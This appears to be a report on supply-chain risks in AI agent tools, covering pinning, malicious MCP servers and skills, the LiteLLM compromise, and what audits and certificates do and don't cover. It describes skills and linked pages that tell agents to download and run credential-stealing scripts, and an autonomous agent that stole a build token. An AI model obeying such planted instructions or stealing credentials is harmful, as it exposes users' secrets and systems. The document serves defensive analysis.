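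A developer can apply the same method to the tool list. When the developer approves the mail server, the host stores a hash of every tool's name, description and parameters. It recomputes the hash at each connection and, if it differs, shows the changes and asks for approval. If tool lists changed as rarely as registry descriptions, 3.3% of which changed within 30 days, a developer with twenty servers would see a request less than once a month. Tool lists may change more often, but requests this rare would be easier to take seriously than the dozens that agents produce in a session.

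### A mail server that changed after two days

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark was not involved and had never published an MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the security company that reported the package, the attacker copied the code from Postmark's public repository. The attacker's account seemed to belong to a software engineer with a real name and a history of legitimate projects.

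Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the attacker controlled. The emails still went out, so agents kept reporting success.

The package's long version history covered about two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. These dates don't support Koi's account, which suggests that developers had come to trust the package through long use.

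Koi's estimate of the damage is a guess, as Koi itself acknowledges. It took 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% led to active use, and counted each active user as an organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations, and 300 × 10 to 300 × 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

The email security company Paubox puts total downloads at 1,643, all of which could have been automated. In Tenable's later test, each new version of an npm package drew about 136 automated downloads. At that rate, the 19 version numbers from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 would produce about 2,600. The number of real victims is unknown and could be far below 300.

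Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have kept the backdoor out, but a developer who pinned it two days later would have kept the backdoor even after the package disappeared from npm, because installed copies keep running. The best protection was to check with Postmark whether the package was official. The company advises people to avoid any package that claims to be from Postmark but isn't in its official documentation.

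### A skill whose linked page changed

Pinning can't detect a change outside the pinned files. The security company AIR exploited this weakness with a fake skill that got past Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to design a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and around 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it within a few days, so the skill appeared under a star count earned by the rest of the collection. AIR then advertised it on Instagram.

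The skill linked the agent to stitch-design.ai for instructions on installing Stitch's software. AIR owned that domain, while Google's Stitch is at stitch.withgoogle.com. At first the link led to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

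The skill's own files didn't change, so a hash would have matched before and after the attack. Domain verification wouldn't have helped either, since AIR controlled stitch-design.ai. Hoppe (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that, apart from the address, the instructions were what a good author would write for a new product.

AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure, and AIR was about to launch a managed skill marketplace when it published the result. The method is more credible than the figure because other researchers have also demonstrated it. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky, since a page can change after someone has vetted the skill.

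Before approving a skill, a developer should list every address it tells the agent to visit and confirm who owns each one. It is safer to save a reviewed copy of the linked instructions with the skill and remove the link. The copy will become outdated, but developers can use a hash to check that it hasn't been changed.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious

The largest reported case involved copies of skills for Paperclip, an AI tool. On 2 July 2026, an attacker created a GitHub organisation called "getpaperclipai", imitating the real "paperclipai", and copied the whole project. The cloned skills were on the marketplace skills.sh by 5 July, with files still identical to the originals.

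On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious set-up guide. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, but sent the agent to the guide when Paperclip needed installing. The guide contained instructions to download and run a program that collected passwords and keys. By then the skills were on the marketplace's trending list. They stayed available until 2 August, when skills.sh and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of a report from Zenity Labs.

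The skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but the researchers warn that this isn't a count of users. On 11 July, the leading skill had 7,800 installs and all six together had 46,600, so the six counts must have been almost equal. People or agents were apparently installing the skills as a set. If that continued, 1.7 million installs would mean the set was installed about 280,000 times, including repeated and automated installs. Some installs also happened while the skills were harmless. Although Zenity sells agent security, it correctly warned that installs aren't users, a caveat TechRadar left out of its headline about 1.7 million downloads.

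Pinning the skills to a commit from 5 July would have kept the clean guide, but a developer who waited a week after the skills first appeared would have installed the malicious one. As with npm packages, the waiting period has to restart whenever the files change.

### What a pinned server still downloads

A tool server usually depends on dozens of other packages, and pinning the server doesn't necessarily pin them. In September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of 18 popular npm packages, including debug and chalk. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* explains that these were indirect dependencies of the official MCP development kit for TypeScript, which put many servers at risk even though nobody had tampered with the servers.

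The security company Corelight tracked the dependencies of an MCP server pinned to one release on a workstation in its lab. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* that the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including one that handles encryption.

The project had a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. But the launcher, uvx, ignored it and used the package's looser list of requirements. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whichever versions PyPI offered at the time.

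Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build. Corelight chose this small sample itself, so the proportion isn't an estimate for all servers. Corelight's James Lagermann said every administrator he had talked to used at least one server that fetched dependencies this way, but he didn't give the number of administrators.

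Complete pinning did work. Corelight fixed five servers to exact commits, installed each one once from a lock file with hashes, started them directly and switched off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their installed packages never changed.

None of this is possible with a remote server, because its code runs on the operator's machines. The developer can pin the server's address and store a hash of its tool list. Kraishan recommends that clients ask for consent again if the host changes. But the operator can start copying every message without changing the address or the list, so the developer of the mail agent has to trust the operator with each request.

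### Delayed updates and missed fixes

A fully pinned server doesn't receive security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages, including some security-sensitive ones, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Somebody has to check which outdated packages are vulnerable, since some may not be.

A common compromise is to wait a few days before accepting each new version. In the hijackings of npm and PyPI packages that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, a week's wait would have avoided 40 of the 41 malicious versions. Suppose, with otherwise invented figures, that one update in 1,000 is malicious and 50 in 1,000 fix a flaw that attackers could use. Waiting a week before every update then avoids about 0.98 malicious installations per 1,000 updates. If attackers exploit each unfixed flaw during that week with probability *q*, waiting also allows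 50*q* break-ins. The two are equal when

50*q* = 0.98, so *q* ≈ 2%.

If both kinds of attack do the same damage, waiting is better only when *q* is below 2%. A flaw in the code that reads incoming email is easy for outsiders to reach, so its *q* could be well above 2%. A flaw in a feature that the agent never uses may have a *q* near zero. It therefore makes sense to delay routine updates but install urgent fixes early. An attacker can call any release a security fix, so the developer should look for a vulnerability notice from someone other than the package's author and read what changed.

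The security consultancy Bishop Fox advises companies to review community packages before adopting them, pin them, and review them again before updating. Lagermann told Zorz that the servers he maintains are checked nightly for known vulnerabilities, and that he updates an affected server the next morning. This takes continuing work, but it avoids both installing every update immediately and leaving a server unchanged for months.

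How well a waiting period works depends on who is looking for malware during it. Researchers spotted the two fake PyPI packages from the Paperclip attacker within two hours of publication. The backdoored version of postmark-mcp seems to have stayed on npm for about eight days, and the malicious set-up guide was available for 22 days. A week's wait would have been enough for the PyPI packages, but probably not for postmark-mcp, and certainly not for the set-up guide.

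## Audits and certifications

Instead of reviewing a tool themselves, developers can rely on a professional who has examined the tool or its maker. Vendors advertise the results with badges such as "SOC 2" or "ISO 27001 certified". Most of these badges concern how a company is run, and few cover the file that a developer installs.

### What each examination covers

| Examination | Subject | Period | Examiner |
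|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | The source code of one version | That version only | Security firm |
| Penetration test | A running system, which testers try to break into | The days or weeks of the test | Security firm |
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of a company's controls | A single date | Licensed accountants |
| SOC 2 Type II | The design of the controls, and whether they worked | Usually 3 to 12 months | Licensed accountants |
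| ISO 27001 | How a company manages information security | Three years, with yearly checks | Accredited certification body |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI systems | Three years, with yearly checks | Accredited certification body |
| AIUC-1 | Particular AI agents and the controls around them | One year, with tests every three months | The company AIUC and an auditor it accredits |

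The company under examination normally pays for all of these, although foundations and large users sometimes pay for code audits of open-source projects.

A code audit comes closest to telling the developer of the mail agent what they want to know, because the auditors read the mail server's code and may find both honest mistakes and hidden behaviour. A penetration test is good at finding flaws that outsiders could exploit, but it is weaker evidence of the author's honesty. The testers are trying to break in, and a server that forwards every message to its owner can still be hard to break into.

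For a SOC 2 report, accountants assess a company's controls against criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Controls are rules and safeguards, such as a rule that a second engineer approves every release. For a Type I report, the accountants judge whether the rule would work if people followed it. For a Type II report, they also look for evidence that people followed it, usually by checking a sample.

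Suppose, with invented figures, that a company made 300 releases in a year and skipped the approval for three of them. If the accountants check 25 releases at random, the chance that they miss all three is

(275 × 274 × 273) / (300 × 299 × 298) ≈ 0.77.

A Type II report is therefore decent evidence that a company usually follows its rules, but poor evidence that it never breaks them.

In a SOC 2 audit, accountants give an opinion rather than a pass or fail. The opinion can include reservations and a list of controls that failed, none of which appears on a website badge. The criteria may also change soon. The AICPA began consulting on new ones in October (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*) and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

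ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's process for managing AI, including assigned responsibilities and risk assessments. It does not test whether an agent resists planted instructions. A companion standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

### Certificates for agents

AIUC-1 is the most prominent certificate written specifically for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

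*What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the AIUC-1 process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to include. AIUC then compares the company's practices with the standard and helps it fix any gaps. Next, AIUC tests the agents for problems such as planted instructions, leaked data and unsafe tool calls, and an auditor reviews the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, so this is an insider's account.

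The testing makes AIUC-1 more relevant to agents than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba, another accredited auditor, says auditors review production code, settings and logs, and that each agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. But Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor has a lot of freedom to decide what to submit.

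The scheme gained ground between June and November 2026:

- In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting companies show an AIUC-1 mark in its STAR Registry, a public list of the security controls of cloud and AI providers.
- In October, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, as The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains.
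- On 4 November, Sensiba (2026) announced that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation as an assessor.
- On 18 November, the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" with the certificate, as reported by Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*.

This is evidence of demand for the certificate, but it isn't evidence that certified agents cause less harm. Some of the endorsements also aren't independent. The Cloud Security Alliance lists itself as a contributor to AIUC-1, so its decision to display the mark isn't an outside judgment of the standard.

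STAR for AI, the alliance's programme for AI companies, is based on a list of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A STAR entry can rest on a company's own answers to a questionnaire or on an outside audit, so a listing means little until the buyer checks which was used. The company pays in either case.

These schemes are meant for companies that sell agents. The unknown author of a free mail server is unlikely to have any of these certificates. If the mail agent were certified, the certificate would cover the tools in scope at the time, and adding a new server would change the system the auditors had examined. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit included, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from the maker of a customer-service agent,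 says that certified companies receive a badge for their sales material and a full audit report, which is the more useful of the two to ask for.

### How malware got into LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that lets developers send requests to more than 100 models in a single format. It had about 3.5 million downloads a day in March 2026, and its website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI.

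The attack started with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source security scanner, which LiteLLM's developers ran each time they built their software. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a mistake in Trivy's build settings and stole a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but didn't cut off all access at once.

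On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Actions component to malicious code and publish a malicious version of the scanner. Projects that had pinned the component to a tag instead of a commit could receive the malicious code.

In Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer name three weaknesses that let the attack spread to their project:

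- Their build process didn't pin Trivy to a version.
- All the steps of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could reach secrets meant for other steps.
- The passwords for publishing releases were stored in that environment and stayed valid for a long time.

The malicious scanner could therefore read the publishing passwords. In some accounts, the poisoned build then published the malicious packages, but according to LiteLLM's incident report, the attackers uploaded them directly to PyPI. SOCRadar thinks these accounts describe different stages of the same attack.

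LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and ran its malicious code when a program loaded the package. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later with a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware ran even if nothing used LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud passwords, SSH keys, database passwords and keys for AI services. Many victims may not have chosen LiteLLM themselves, because agent frameworks such as CrewAI and DSPy depend on it.

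A bug in the malware exposed the attack by starting so many copies of it that machines crashed, and engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both versions about 40 minutes after the first one appeared. FutureSearch, where the researcher Callum McMahon investigated the crash, said it was the first to alert PyPI, according to TechInformed.

SOCRadar writes that 40 minutes at LiteLLM's usual rate means hundreds of thousands of automated installs. Its own figure of 3.4 million downloads a day gives a lower number:

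3,400,000 × 40 / 1,440 ≈ 94,000.

That covers downloads of every version, including older ones that developers had pinned. Traffic may have been above average at that hour, but the malicious versions probably had fewer than 100,000 downloads.

### Most of the exposure came earlier

In August 2026, SOCRadar analysed records of files that the attackers had apparently taken from companies' build systems. Of the 2,188 organisations in the records, 2,085 (95%) first appeared before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM packages were published. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious version of Trivy came out.

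At most 103 of these organisations could therefore have been exposed first through LiteLLM. SOCRadar still attributes more than 2,500 exposed companies to the "LiteLLM" attack in its headline, although its own analysis points to Trivy for nearly all of them. The records may omit developers who installed LiteLLM on their own laptops, because the files came from build systems. SOCRadar also warns that the totals represent potential exposure, not confirmed victims, and it has high confidence in only 56% of the matches.

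The main danger to these organisations therefore came from a security scanner, Trivy. A scanner, like a guardrail, needs access to whatever it checks, and many companies had also given Trivy access to their passwords.

### What a sound certificate would have covered

Version 1.82.6 of LiteLLM was clean and version 1.82.7 stole passwords, but LiteLLM displayed the same badges before and after 1.82.7 appeared. No one could use the badges to tell the two versions apart, however carefully the auditors had worked.

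A SOC 2 Type II report covers a period that has already ended, so a report issued before 24 March could not have covered LiteLLM version 1.82.7. A code audit of LiteLLM's GitHub repository wouldn't have found the malicious code either, because the attackers never put it in the main branch. Apostol writes in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that compliance audits set baseline policies and don't by themselves stop malware that arrives through a dependency.

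A careful audit might still have made the attack less likely. Auditors can find long-lived passwords in a shared environment, and TechInformed points out that the SOC 2 criteria let them report failures in managing suppliers. If an auditor had insisted on short-lived passwords, the attackers might not have been able to publish anything. So an honest certificate can be some evidence that a company is harder to break into, even though it doesn't cover any particular release.

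Anyone could see LiteLLM's badges, but the company offered the reports behind them on request to customers on its enterprise plan, so the people who most needed the details were the least likely to get them.

### The allegations against Delve

LiteLLM had obtained its certifications with help from Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing audits. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, Delve promised certifications in days instead of months and had raised money at a valuation of $300 million.

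Shortly before the attack on LiteLLM, an anonymous Substack post accused Delve of selling fake compliance. According to Infinity Compliance, the post alleged that most of Delve's SOC 2 reports came from one template, that the auditors' conclusions were written before anyone reviewed the evidence, and that auditors advertised as US-based were firms operating from India through American shell companies. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo.

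Shared wording is the weakest of these points, since auditors commonly reuse standard text. The claim that the reports consistently showed no security incidents and no staff changes is harder to explain innocently. If each company had a 90% chance of such a quiet period, the chance that 50 unrelated companies all had one would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a pattern across the reports doesn't prove that LiteLLM, or any other particular company, lacked the controls described in its report.

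Delve denied the allegations. On 20 March, it said that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, issue the reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. It later compared itself to tax software and said, "We have never signed an audit report." Its co-founder called the allegations falsified and "AI-generated". On 24 March, the day of the attack on LiteLLM, Delve offered its customers free new audits and penetration tests.

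Even if the denial is entirely true, an auditor that got most of its work through Delve's network would have a reason to keep Delve happy, as well as the company it was auditing.

On 3 April, Delve said an internal investigation had found evidence of a breach by someone posing as a customer. The next day it confirmed it had split from its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Infinity Compliance. WeMoral also mentions a class action. The reported breach doesn't settle whether the audits were sound, because a leaked document can be genuine even if someone obtained it dishonestly. The split with Y Combinator doesn't settle it either.

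LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would seek new SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certifications with Vanta, another compliance software company, and would find independent auditors. It didn't blame Delve for the attack, and nothing in the known chain of events involved Delve.

### Who pays the auditor

A company that pays for its own audit wants to pass, and an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Zeltser describes audit firms competing for repeat business with promises of "fast and easy" SOC 2 audits.

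A vendor that can choose its auditor may get a bad product certified even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad product, and their mistakes are independent. A vendor that takes a bad product to five auditors has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of getting at least one pass, and customers never learn about the failures.

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also helps companies fix problems before it tests their agents. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them money, because they would have to pay claims when certified agents fail.

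This is a reasonable answer for the kinds of damage the insurance covers. An insurer that pays for the theft of customer data has good reason to test for that risk. The argument is weaker if a certified company doesn't buy the insurance, or if nobody can trace the loss to the agent.

### What happened with web trust seals

The best evidence on lenient certification comes from website privacy seals. Organisations began selling these in the late 1990s for sites to display to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one.

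Edelman assessed about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site's sign-up form a unique email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware. Edelman, who was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests.

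| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.45, so a visitor who saw the seal should have cut their odds that the site was trustworthy by more than half.

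Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Sites with something to hide had the most to gain from looking trustworthy, and TRUSTe certified them. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and Edelman's research, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software known to install itself without consent and disguise itself as a printer driver.

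One objection is that complex commercial sites tend to seek seals and have more ways to fail an automated test. The TRUSTe result remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. TRUSTe (2006) objected to the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. But a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still certify many bad sites if enough of them apply or if it rejects the wrong applicants.

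TRUSTe never promised what SiteAdvisor measured. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules. Even if TRUSTe was honest, its seal was a poor guide for visitors, who took it as a sign of good behaviour in general. A developer who takes a SOC 2 badge as evidence that a package is free of malware makes the same mistake.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Three of the 287 sites with its seal were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites. At that rate, the chance of three or fewer is about 7%, and in Edelman's analysis the difference isn't statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate for the seal is negative,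 but also not significant.

The study is strong evidence that a lenient seal can attract untrustworthy companies, but only weak evidence that a strict one works. Strictness also had drawbacks. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 5.4% figure is higher because it covers only members on the list of popular sites. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so some may have been better or worse when they joined. The pattern fits a certifier that gained its reputation from well-known early members and then sold that reputation to others. The companies that hold AIUC-1 in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide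 to those certified later.

### Examining the released files

Audits would improve if auditors examined the package that users download and listed its hash in the certificate. LiteLLM did something similar after the attack. Its staff checked its last 20 versions, the security firm Veria Labs reviewed them independently, and the company published hashes of the versions it considered clean.

An attacker who steals a publishing password can upload a new package but can't change the list of approved hashes if someone else controls it. An installer that accepted only listed files would have refused LiteLLM version 1.82.7. The way the attack worked strongly supports this conclusion, but it isn't a test of such a system, and LiteLLM's review took place only after the damage. A certificate tied to a file is only as reliable as the examination behind it. For a remote server there is no file to examine,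 so auditors would need continuing access to the operator's machines.

### Expiry and surprise tests

A certificate that covers an exact version should expire when the version changes. If a mail server has a new release every week, a yearly audit covers one release in 52, and quarterly tests cover four. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had changed after approval, which shows that this gap in coverage matters, although nobody seems to have measured what automatic expiry would achieve.

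If every update voids a tool's certificate, its author has a reason to delay security fixes. Auditors could reduce this problem by reviewing only the changes between versions. An installer could also show which version auditors last examined and let the developer decide whether to proceed.

A vendor can prepare for tests that run on a known schedule. A dishonest vendor could even set up its remote server to behave well only when it detects the tester's account, so surprise tests would have to come from accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

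The best evidence for surprise checks comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. In a field experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other technicians re-measure a random sample of the readings. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories reduced their pollution.

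The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much the surprise checks achieved alone. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than a company's honesty. Still, the experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked. A registry could copy the arrangement by collecting fees from all the vendors it lists and assigning the auditors itself.

### Publishing failures

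If certifiers published failed audits, a vendor that failed with four auditors before passing with a fifth would have all five results on record. Edelman similarly proposed requiring certifiers to publish the complaints they receive, much as the US government publishes complaints about airlines.

There is only a little evidence that publicity influences certifiers. TRUSTe stopped updating its public list of complaints in June 2004 and resumed in spring 2006, after Edelman had circulated a draft of the study. The timing suggests that certifiers care about outside criticism, but this is one case, and the updated list still showed no action against members.

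Publishing failures could also discourage honest vendors from submitting to a hard test. A certifier could give vendors time to fix a problem before publishing it, as security researchers often do. The publication rule would have to cover every certifier, since vendors could otherwise go to one that keeps failures private.

### Making certifiers liable

Edelman also suggested that certifiers should be liable for their worst mistakes. Neither TRUSTe nor BBBOnLine accepted such responsibility, and TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

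Suppose a certifier earns a fee *f* for approving a bad applicant and has to pay damages *L* with probability *q*. If money is its only concern, it approves the applicant whenever

*f* > *qL*.

TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year. At that fee, if a certifier paid damages for one wrongful approval in 100, the damages would have to exceed about $800,000 to remove the incentive to approve companies that should fail. With agent tools, the share of wrongful approvals that lead to damages may be very low, because many victims may never notice the harm. Publishing failures and testing more often would raise that share and make liability more effective.

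Edelman notes that people have sued credit rating agencies and auditors over bad approvals, with varying success. If certifiers were liable, they would pass the cost on to vendors or refuse to certify anything unusual. AIUC's insurance contracts create some of the same pressure as liability, for as long as customers buy them.

### The cost to small projects

Most of these improvements would make certificates more expensive, and small open-source projects can't afford the existing ones. A fee also fails Spence's test for a signal of honesty, because dishonest authors pay no more than honest ones. A criminal group with stolen money may even find the fee easier to pay than a volunteer who gives the software away would.

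Developers can therefore learn very little from a small project's lack of a certificate. If registries or buyers required certificates, they would exclude many honest volunteers along with dishonest authors, and the remaining large vendors would face less competition.

Users could share the cost of an audit. If 200 companies used the mail server and a code audit cost $20,000, each would pay $100, far less than its own review would cost. But each company would benefit even if only the others paid, so somebody has to organise the payments. If the server had a major release every month and each needed a full audit, the yearly cost would rise to $240,000, or $1,200 per company. Auditing the whole server once and then only the changes would be much cheaper, and this approach would suit small tools best because they have less code to read.
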